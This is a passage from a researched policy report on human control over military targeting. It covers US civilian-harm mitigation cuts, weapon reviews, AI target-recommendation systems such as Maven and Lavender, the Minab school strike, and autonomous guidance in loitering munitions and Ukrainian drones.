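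The Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to come into use on 1 October 2025. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report obtained by The Intercept (2026). As of April 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a formal decision on the proposals. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the programme in 2025. Both accounts can be right, since the department could stop most of the work without formally cancelling it.

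The inspector general concluded in May 2026 that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives and might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which the law requires it to have. Some of the delay came before the cuts, because the department had trouble hiring qualified people and the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The policy office rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, and the Joint Staff maintained that the department still met its legal duties. According to The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

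On the day the report came out, the commander of American forces in the war with Iran said the US could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database was meant to help with such checks. Without it, the military also has less evidence to judge whether its estimates are accurate.

Approval rules may also have loosened. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. If so, officers who once had to ask a superior can now approve some strikes themselves.

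The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by its operations in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The figure excludes deaths in the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. It can't be used to work out how many people the programme would have saved, because operations also changed that year. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that cutting the programme raised the risk of civilian casualties and of failed strikes.

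Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection program that he cut, and criticism may lead to its partial restoration (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). In September 2026, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters, but the United States, which had helped found the group, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

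### The 2022 declaration on explosive weapons

Governments have also worked together to try to limit the effects of weapons. In Dublin in November 2022, more than 80 states endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They included the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia, China or Israel.

The endorsing states committed to restrict or refrain from using explosive weapons in populated areas, "as appropriate", when they expect the use to harm civilians or civilian objects. They also agreed to train their forces, to collect and share data where feasible, to help victims, and to consider foreseeable indirect effects when planning attacks. The last commitment goes further than the American casualty formula, since indirect effects include the later loss of water and power.

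The declaration is not legally binding, and a state could endorse it without giving up any weapon. It sets no maximum warhead size or minimum distance from homes, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets each government decide when to show restraint.

It is therefore difficult to tell whether a state has implemented the declaration. Norway hosted the first follow-up conference in Oslo in 2024, but attending a conference or issuing a policy does not show that commanders now choose smaller weapons. Showing that would require records of which weapons they used in towns, what harm they expected and what harm occurred. The United States endorsed the commitment on data and then stopped funding its database, which gives reason for doubt. Other states may have done better, but their endorsements alone are not evidence that they have.

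### Judging proportionality before the strike point is known

Most of the methods above start from a known aim point. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon may not have one, but she must still weigh the expected harm against the military advantage before activating the weapon.

After a weapon is activated, civilians can arrive and the military advantage of the attack can shrink, as in the case of the tanks and the blown-up bridge. The ICRC adds that commanders are not allowed to count speculative gains as military advantage.

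Not knowing the strike point also increases the number of people the commander has to consider. Suppose a weapon searches a circle with a radius of 100 metres and can strike anywhere inside it. Anyone in the search area, or just outside it but within the warhead's reach, could be near the explosion. With the same 5,000 people per square kilometre, the numbers are:

| Harmful radius of the warhead | People within reach if the strike point is known | People who could be within reach if it is unknown |
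|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 10 | 245 |
| 100 m | 157 | 628 |

A single strike with the smaller warhead still reaches only about 10 people on average. But the commander does not know which people it will reach, so she needs information about where all 245 people are and whether any are crowded together.

One reply is that she does not need to know the exact strike point if she can limit the worst case. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already allow a version of this for moving targets, whose position when the weapon explodes is uncertain. Analysts can draw a circle around each protected object near the target's possible route, instead of around the target itself. If they are reasonably confident that the target will be outside all the circles when the weapon explodes, the collateral damage estimate is low.

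Planners could do the same for a weapon that searches. Suppose a square kilometre of farmland contains 20 small houses, far enough apart that the circles around them do not overlap. If the warhead's harmful radius is 25 metres, the circles cover about 4% of the land, and the weapon could operate over the rest. If the radius is 100 metres, they cover about 63%. A warhead with a smaller harmful radius can make a larger search area acceptable, provided that the weapon reliably does not strike inside the circles.

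The commander can then compare the greatest harm that any strike could foreseeably cause with the smallest advantage that any strike could bring. If that harm would not be excessive in relation to that advantage, she does not need to predict which strike will happen. If the weapon can strike several times, she also has to consider the combined harm, so she needs a limit on the number of strikes too.

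This reply works in empty desert, at sea and on thinly populated farmland if the commander's information is recent. It is much weaker in a town. If there is a house every 40 metres in each direction, ruling out everything within 25 metres of a house leaves only about 3% of the ground, and ruling out everything within 100 metres leaves none. An army that needs to fight there would have to use a different weapon or accept a less cautious estimate, such as the average harm across all possible strikes.

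The worst-case estimate is also only as reliable as the map and assumptions behind it. The American method for moving targets accounts for uncertainty about the target's position, but someone has already identified the target. An autonomous weapon may also strike an object that no one meant to attack, or harm people who arrived after the last survey.

Indirect harm is harder to limit by drawing circles around houses. A tank may be 200 metres from the nearest home but next to an electricity substation that supplies a hospital several kilometres away. Planners could also draw a circle around the substation if they knew it supplied the hospital.

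## Control before launch: planning, rules of engagement and target recommendations

Armed forces exercise much of their control over weapons before anyone fires. By the time a pilot takes off, other people have usually chosen the target, considered whether it is lawful, estimated the harm and picked the weapon. Intelligence staff at a headquarters far from the aircraft are the people most likely to know, for example, that a substation supplies a hospital.

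### One air strike from aim to assessment

Armed forces call the whole process the targeting cycle. Merel Ekelhof studied it through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, she follows a routine mission in which an F-16 bombs a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves by GPS to a set of coordinates. The work divides roughly like this:

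| Step | Who does it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Political leaders and senior commanders | What the operation should achieve, and within what limits |
| Target development | Intelligence staff | What the compound is and why striking it would help |
| Legal advice | Military lawyers | What to advise the commander about the strike's legality |
| Choice of weapon | Planners at headquarters | Which bombs to use, how many, where they should land and what harm to expect |
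| Approval | A commander, at a higher level if the expected harm is greater | Whether to attack, and with what restrictions |
| Execution | The pilot | When to release the bombs |
| Assessment | The pilot, then intelligence staff | Whether the bombs hit and what they achieved |

The pilot receives the results as a target package. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, the collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. In this case the collateral damage estimate is low, provided the crew follows the measures the planners set.

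In the air, the pilot's main task is to fly to where the bombs can reach the compound. He can't see it through the cloud, so he relies on the coordinates and the people who checked them. Because the expected harm is low, he may not need anyone's permission to release. The bomb's computer indicates the best moment, he presses the switch, and the JDAMs guide themselves to the coordinates. Afterwards he can report little about the damage, so others may have to collect more information on the strike's effects.

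Some targets appear too late for this much preparation. A missile launcher that comes out of hiding may be gone in half an hour, so the crew takes off with little more than an area to patrol and receives its target by radio. Ekelhof describes the steps in these urgent strikes as largely the same but faster. The briefing contains only what the pilot needs to hit the target, and sometimes the pilot doesn't know what kind of target it is or why someone wants it destroyed. In other urgent strikes, the pilot has to do more of the checking because nobody at headquarters has had time.

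### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force, and who has to approve it. For example, they might require a pilot to see the target before firing. A government can make them stricter than the law, but it can't use them to permit what the law forbids.

Under these rules, the F-16 pilot who releases his bombs without calling anyone is using authority that a commander gave him in advance for strikes of that kind. If there had been houses near the compound, the commander might have kept the authority to approve the strike.

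A government can therefore loosen or tighten control over all its weapons without altering them. If the Pentagon has lowered the approval level for lethal force, as current and former officials told Allam, the same aircraft and bombs are now used under less senior supervision. Outsiders usually learn of such a change from leaks, if at all.

### Who is in control when the work is divided?

Ekelhof's pilot gathers no intelligence about the compound and does no legal analysis. He is confident that the strike is lawful because he trusts his superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. He resembles the person in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, although he has read a description of the target.

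Ekelhof argues that control over the strike is distributed among many people, and sometimes machines, at different stages of the process, rather than absent. She would therefore ask whether the military organisation as a whole ensures meaningful control over the decisions that matter. Asking whether the pilot has it is probably the wrong question. She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of how targeting works could weaken existing law.

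This account describes a planned air strike well, and it usefully corrects the idea that control depends entirely on the moment when someone pulls a trigger. But people can easily claim that "the organisation was in control" after any attack, even one in which everyone assumed that somebody else had checked.

Article 36 had already partly answered this. Its test applied to the people who plan or decide on an attack, so it did not require the pilot to know everything. In a discussion paper of November 2017, a few months before Ekelhof's post, Article 36 asked whether a commander could know enough about when and where force might be applied to assess the "effectiveness, legality and desirability of initiating an attack". On this view, many people can share the work, but their information has to be combined in one informed judgement about a specific attack.

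A targeting process can fail this test even if everyone in it is competent. Ekelhof notes that when a headquarters approves a target, it often has not yet considered which weapon to use. Suppose lawyers agree in March that a compound is a military objective, planners assign a large bomb to it in April, and a pilot drops the bomb in May, after families have moved in next door. Each may have done their job correctly, but nobody has considered what that bomb would do to those families. The judgement Article 36 wants has to be made after the weapon, aim point and time are known, and someone has to be able to call off the strike if the facts change.

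The F-16 mission probably passes if the commander who ordered it saw the complete target package and the intelligence was recent. If the intelligence was old, the cloud would have kept the pilot from noticing.

### What weapon reviews test

Some control comes years before there is a target at all, in the weapon reviews that article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. They cover new "means and methods" of warfare as well as new weapons. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a paper for SIPRI, divides a typical review into three steps:

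1. Reviewers check whether a treaty or customary law already bans or restricts the weapon.
2. If not, they apply the general rules, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
3. If no rule settles the matter, they ask whether the weapon offends "the principles of humanity" or "the dictates of public conscience".

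Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to imagine every possible misuse. They can also attach conditions. For example, they might approve a weapon that is lawful at sea but unlawful in a town, on the condition that the rules of engagement limit its use to the sea.

Hardly anyone outside a government can tell how well its weapons reviews work. In an April 2016 briefing paper, Article 36 counted fewer than 30 states known to have a review process, and six that had outlined theirs during the talks on autonomous weapons. No state has to publish its reviews or even disclose that one is taking place, and no international body checks them. Article 36 also said there was little evidence that reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon. Given this secrecy, there would be little public evidence whether or not they had, but a government that wants credit for its reviews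 could release some.

The 2016 paper's main objection was that reviewers have no standard to apply. International law has no clear rule on how much human control a weapon requires, so two governments could review the same autonomous weapon, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the law. Article 36 wanted states to agree on a rule before relying on national reviews.

In 2017 it combined the two. A treaty would require meaningful human control, and national reviews would test whether a weapon allowed it. Article 36 suggested questions for the reviewers:

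- Which objects and people fit the target profile, including those that are not targets, and how has anyone tested this?
- Can the commander limit the area and the time tightly enough to judge each use of force?
- Are the physical effects acceptable, given the uncertainty about where and when the weapon will strike?
- What does the weapon report back, and can the commander switch it off or change its limits?
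- Who answers for the weapon's technical performance, as well as for the order to use it?

Article 36 did not say what standard a weapon must meet to pass a review, and it stressed that reviews would not be enough without the treaty obligation. A review can establish only that a commander could control the weapon, because whether she does so depends on how she uses it.

The 2017 paper also called for a new review when a military connects existing equipment in a new way. If a drone that a person previously controlled starts receiving targets or firing instructions from a separate computer system, reviewers should examine the combination, even though the drone itself is unchanged.

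### Software that recommends targets

The ICRC doesn't count decision support systems as autonomous weapons, because they don't fire anything. They may sort intelligence, mark possible targets on a map or suggest which aircraft to send, and then a person decides.

Software that proposes targets may need a legal review. Boulanin writes that a surveillance system counts as a means of warfare if it collects and processes information for targeting, and software that proposes targets is closer to the attack than such a system. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews. The duty arguably binds all states anyway, but nobody can compel either government to show that it has carried out a review.

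The system with the most public documentation is the American military's Maven Smart System, built largely by the software company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

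Maven's image-recognition software searches satellite and drone pictures and puts a yellow box around anything that may be a target. People are supposed to check the software's labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of the boxed objects, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack, all in the same program. Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which can answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

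Maven therefore plays a part in nearly every step in the table above, from target development to assessment. It could make it easier for commanders to reach the informed judgement that Article 36 wants, because they can see the target, the available weapons and nearby civilians on one screen. Before Maven, officers had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

### Gaza

The most detailed account of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza is an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

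The officers said that early in the war the army let them treat Lavender's output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm the target was a man. By their account, the army had approved the system for general use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 10% were wrong.

At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could review a list of 37,000 in less than three working days. If the 10% error rate held for the entire list, the system wrongly identified about 3,700 people as militants, and checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them.

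The Israeli military disputed the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are specific and consistent with each other, but no outside investigator has had access to the software, the sample or the records of individual approvals. It is also unknown how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or whether the officer's 20 seconds was typical.

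### The 2026 strikes on Iran

American officials have been much more open about using AI against Iran, at least in general terms. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. His spokesman told Bloomberg that AI did the first screening of incoming data, which left analysts free to verify it.

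American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, starting on 28 February. Within a month, the joint American and Israeli campaign had hit 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). After three weeks, the American strikes had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026).

The Pentagon has not said how long target reviews took. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to check the intelligence, but he gave no figure.

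Maven may have reduced the staff needed for targeting more than it increased the pace of strikes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army unit using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets the military could strike in a day, but that is hard to reconcile with Cooper's comparison, which Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) also reports. He called the opening attack nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003, so the military could already strike at roughly half this pace without Maven.

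Suppose a cell has to handle 1,000 targets in a day and each member works eight hours. A cell of 2,000 people would have 16 hours of staff time for each target, while a cell of 20 would have less than ten minutes. Much of the lost time probably mattered little, since Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. But 3% of 16 hours is still 29 minutes, about three times what the small cell could give each target even if it only did analysis. Nobody has disclosed how many people reviewed targets for the strikes on Iran, so this example only illustrates how reducing clerical work can also reduce the time for thinking.

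### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) says a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to a "targeting error" by the US military. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard base and that its building had once been part of the base.

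The press has reported several causes, including outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Orenstein, officials have said that an error by the AI itself is unlikely. The Pentagon began a fuller investigation in March and had not released its findings by late November. The public therefore does not know whether Maven recommended the school as a target, what the reviewers saw on their screens, or whether anyone looked at a recent photograph.

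An outdated database entry is enough to explain the strike, whether or not AI was involved. Tomahawk cruise missiles, the type that hit the school, fly to a location that people have given them, as the JDAMs do in Ekelhof's example. If the building was still listed as part of the base, everyone later in the process could have followed procedure and still treated it as a military target. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have contributed even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence, because it can spread existing failures faster and leave people less room to question them.

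That is plausible but unproven for Minab, and the remedy may be partly the same either way. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* proposes that the legal duty to verify targets should include checking that any AI involved is accurate and reliable. If the AI draws on old records, the check would have to cover those records too.

### When approval stops being a judgement

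As far as anyone knows, a human approved the strikes in both wars, so both militaries can say that people made the final decisions. But approval, like an air-defence operator's veto, is control only if the person has the time, information and authority to refuse.

Speed makes this harder even if the software is good. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. At 100 recommendations a day, one wrong target gets through. At 1,000 a day, ten get through, and probably more, because hurried reviewers catch fewer errors and tend to trust a system that is right 98% of the time. An army that strikes ten times as fast would need a tenth of the error rate to make the same number of mistakes per day.

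Commanders help set this pace by deciding how many targets they want, and Feldstein thinks American leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards winning. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Software can keep proposing targets after that, but the best ones have gone, so each new strike is likely to bring less military advantage for the same risk to civilians.

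As defenders of these systems argue, software could prevent some of the mistakes that tired people with paper maps make, such as bombing the wrong building. There is little evidence so far that it does. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Other changes in how the United States fought there may explain the rise. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm, so developers don't build them.

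Lewis worries more about whether anyone checks the results of a decision than about whether a person or a machine makes it. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one.

By September Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Whether this helps depends on what data the new software uses. A program that compares an old database entry with last week's satellite image might detect that part of a base has become a school, but one that relies on the same database as the software that proposed the target will probably miss the change.

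## How loitering munitions and attack drones change these controls

Correcting an outdated target record prevents a mistaken strike only if the correction reaches the weapon, or the person guiding it, in time. With many loitering munitions and attack drones, an operator watches the target through the weapon's camera and can call off the strike in the last seconds. She may know more about the target than a pilot who bombs coordinates through cloud. But she needs a radio link to the weapon, and in Ukraine both armies work hard to jam these links. When the link fails, the outcome depends on what the weapon can do by itself.

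### What "autonomous" can refer to

Advertisements and news reports often confuse four functions:

- remote piloting, in which a person steers the weapon using the picture from its camera;
- self-navigation, in which the weapon follows a route or works out where it is;
- holding a lock, in which a person chooses an object and the weapon then follows and strikes it;
- selecting a target by sensor, in which the weapon strikes an object because it matches a target profile, although nobody chose that object.

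The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects its target by sensor. A drone that flies itself hundreds of kilometres to a refinery chosen by planners is therefore not an autonomous weapon.

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with ground robots and drones but no infantry. People still steered the machines remotely, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and CSIS found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably.

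Manufacturers can use the word "autonomous" just as loosely. The Israeli company Elbit Systems advertised its SkyStriker as "fully autonomous" and able to strike "operator-designated targets" (quoted in Bode and Watts, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, 2023). The ICRC would not call the weapon autonomous if an operator designates every target.

Software that keeps a drone locked on to a target can end up selecting a different one. Suppose an operator locks a drone on to a lorry, the lorry drives behind a barn, and the software starts tracking a similar lorry that comes out on the other side. The drone then strikes a vehicle that nobody chose. Recognition software raises a similar problem. The operator makes the selection if the software marks possible targets on a screen and she picks one, but the drone is selecting by sensor if it can attack a marked object without her.

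### Three weapons compared

Harpy, the radar-hunting weapon from Sari's comparison, circles until its sensor detects a hostile radar, then dives at it. It has no camera, so nobody can use it to look at the radar or its surroundings before the strike.

According to Bode and Watts, Harpy breaks off its attack and resumes circling if the radar switches off. Only the radar's crew can trigger this response, so it does not give the attacker a veto. The weapon also stays in the air, where a later radar signal can trigger another attack.

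Harpy's search ends when its flight time runs out. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts this limit with the long time that mines can stay in place, and notes that early loitering munitions attacked only one kind of defensive installation. A hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, so these early weapons stayed fairly close to the limits the ICRC describes. It remains unclear whether any armed force has fielded Harpy in an autonomous mode.

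Most newer loitering munitions send video to an operator, who picks or approves the target. Ukraine uses drones with terminal guidance. A pilot flies the drone by video and chooses an object, and the drone then flies the final approach itself.

| | Harpy | Loitering munition with a video link | Drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | People set the category, and the weapon selects a particular radar | The operator picks or approves a particular object | The pilot picks a particular object, and the drone follows it |
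| Area | Planners set it before launch | Planners set it, and the operator can redirect the weapon | The pilot sets it until the lock, and then the drone goes where the target goes |
| Time | A radar signal triggers the strike, within the weapon's flight time | The operator decides when to strike | The pilot decides when to lock on, and the strike follows |
| Effects | Planners choose the weapon, and nobody checks who is nearby through it | Planners choose the weapon, and the operator can look for bystanders and abort | Planners choose the weapon, and the pilot can look for bystanders before the lock |
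| Radio link lost | The search and the strike do not depend on a link | Before approval it should not strike; after approval some models can continue | Before the lock the attack usually fails; after it the drone continues and nobody can stop it |
| Autonomous under the ICRC's definition | Yes | Not if a person chose the object | Not if a person chose the object |

A pilot who uses terminal guidance has more control over which target is hit than a gunner who fires a BONUS shell, because she has seen the particular vehicle. But she may be unable to stop the attack once the drone has locked on. CSIS reports that software could once recognise targets from about 300 metres, but now does so from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions.

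A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes 12 seconds to reach a target locked from 300 metres, 40 seconds from 1 km and 80 seconds from 2 km. In 40 seconds, a lorry moving at 50 km/h covers more than half a kilometre, so the pilot may have chosen it on an empty road but the drone could hit it in a village. With a longer lock range, the pilot still chooses the target but has less control over where it is hit and with what effects.

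### What Bode and Watts found

In 2023, Bode and Watts worked with Article 36 to extend their research on air defence to loitering munitions. They catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired. All 24 seemed able to navigate by themselves to some extent. Manufacturers advertised most of them as needing an operator's approval to strike, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort. At least eight appeared to have software for recognising targets or other objects.

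Bode and Watts conclude that adding these functions has already reduced people's control over some targeting decisions. They have three main concerns:

- people are less certain when and where a weapon will strike, and outsiders cannot tell how operators control it;
- armed forces have used loitering munitions against people and in populated areas;
- governments pay too little attention to how widely the effects can spread, particularly as these weapons gain range.

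Like its air-defence predecessor, the catalogue is weak evidence of how anyone uses the weapons. In a post on the ICRC's blog (2023), the same two researchers warn that much of the information comes from a few sources, often linked to manufacturers. For example, the chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". That statement could attract buyers, but it is not evidence that any soldier has used Switchblade that way.

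Bode and Watts want states to preserve direct human assessment of each target in real time and to ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Read literally, the ban could cover software that only follows a vehicle a pilot has chosen, which Ukraine now uses widely. Banning only machine-learning software that selects targets would address their worry about unpredictable choices and still allow that use.

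### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors, a range of 10 km and a flight time of about 30 minutes. It became famous in 2021 because of one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (UN, 2021). Many newspapers presented the paragraph as evidence that a weapon had attacked soldiers autonomously for the first time.

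The paragraph describes an offensive that Libya's UN-recognised government announced on 27 March 2020 against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

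The panel stated that the weapons could attack without a link to an operator. It did not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or rule out that operators had controlled the weapons in these attacks. 27 March is the date the offensive was announced, not the date of a Kargu-2 strike.

The paragraph also does not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but in context this refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles armed with guns and missiles. People may well have died in the attacks on the convoys, but the UN panel did not attribute any death to a weapon acting by itself.

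STM, the manufacturer, denied that the Kargu-2 could choose and attack a target without an operator pressing a button. STM had earlier advertised the weapon as having "both autonomous and manual modes". A 2018 video advertised autonomous fire-and-forget attacks on coordinates the operator entered, which would mean the weapon flying itself to a chosen place. But the same material seemed to show the weapon detecting a parked pickup truck, which it then struck.

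After the UN report, STM's brochures described the Kargu-2 as autonomous only in navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the weapon. If they are right, the Kargu-2 may have been able to select targets on its own in 2020, but there is no public evidence that it did so in Libya.

### How jamming moves decisions into the weapon

Jamming drowns out the signals between a pilot and a drone with radio noise. CSIS describes small Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers often disrupt its own drones, according to the commander of its drone forces. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

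Small jammers break the link between pilot and drone just before impact. If the pilot can lock on to the target from outside the jammed zone, the drone can cross the last few hundred metres without her. The pilot still chooses the target, and the drone takes over only the final steering.

If jamming covers a much wider area, the pilot may not be able to see the target. Planners can still load a refinery's position and the route to it before launch, because the refinery will not move. But a lorry may have moved by the time the drone arrives, so the attackers have to find a link that works, give up the attack or let the drone look for lorries by itself. Attackers are therefore under the most pressure to let weapons select targets when the targets move.

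Drones can withstand jamming without relying on sensors to select targets. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can keep watching and change her mind. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts the share of drones guided this way at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, though these figures are best treated as rough. The cables can be many kilometres long but are hardly practical for a drone that flies 200 km.

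Operators approve and veto strikes over the same radio link, so jamming can block both. A drone that needs approval for each strike normally won't strike if it loses the link, but nobody can stop one that already has permission to attack whatever matches its target profile. A commander therefore has to decide before launch what the drone should do if it loses contact.

### What Ukraine and Russia use

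Russia and Ukraine have worked increasingly on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In 2024 such drones were still a small part of Ukraine's arsenal. That year its forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5% of a total of nearly two million drones.

Terminal guidance has since become common. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), it came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. Axe reports that from the spring of 2026 the longer-range drones struck Russian supply convoys in a zone reaching about 240 km behind the front.

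One of these drones is the Hornet, from the American company Perennial Autonomy. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets against targets inside Russia in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". The figures come from an unnamed defence source.

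"AI guidance and targeting" could mean that the drone stayed locked on a target chosen by an operator, or that it selected the target itself. According to the Janes reference work on drones, the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, which suggests that it can do both. The figures are evidence that Ukraine uses AI guidance on a large scale, but they do not show how many targets the software chose.

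Russian descriptions do not settle this either. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Фещук, 2026) reported that the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin claimed on Russian state media in July 2026 that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target to software, which might hit a civilian bus. *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reported that he said in October that the Hornet used preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, not "smart AI". The two statements are compatible, since a preset algorithm can select a target, as the one in a BONUS shell does. But neither is good evidence, because Russia benefits from portraying the weapon as both reckless and primitive.

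The best-known success figures come from CSIS's interviews. Drones without autonomous guidance reached their targets about 10 to 20% of the time, and those with it about 70 to 80%. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they are estimates, not results of a controlled test. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50% of the time without autonomous guidance, so it probably helps beginners most. A drone counts as successful if it lands within a reasonable distance of the target, even if it doesn't hit a chosen part of it.

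A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank about 20 km away without AI guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. His account is evidence that the guidance is useful to pilots, but it doesn't show how often drones using it hit the wrong object.

The Ukrainian company ZIR System told CSIS that its software can identify infantry, civilian cars, lorries and tanks, and that a drone can search a set zone and attack without communications. These claims come only from the company. The zone would limit where the drone could attack, but the drone would choose the target, possibly a person. CSIS concluded in 2025 that fully autonomous operation had not yet reached the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to attack.

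Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a developer, told New Scientist that a trial near Bakhmut about two years earlier had already gone further. He said the drones lost contact with their operators after entering an assigned area, then searched for and attacked targets by themselves. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Ukrainians later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. Because this was an active war zone, the discovery does not establish which weapon hit them or what the drones had recognised. According to the same article, the technology is not widely used.

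An operator of Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone received a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, and people still guided most of the final approach, according to CSIS. By June 2026, Ukraine's ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Such software could confirm a target that planners had chosen or pick a new one, depending on what the planners allow.

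### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

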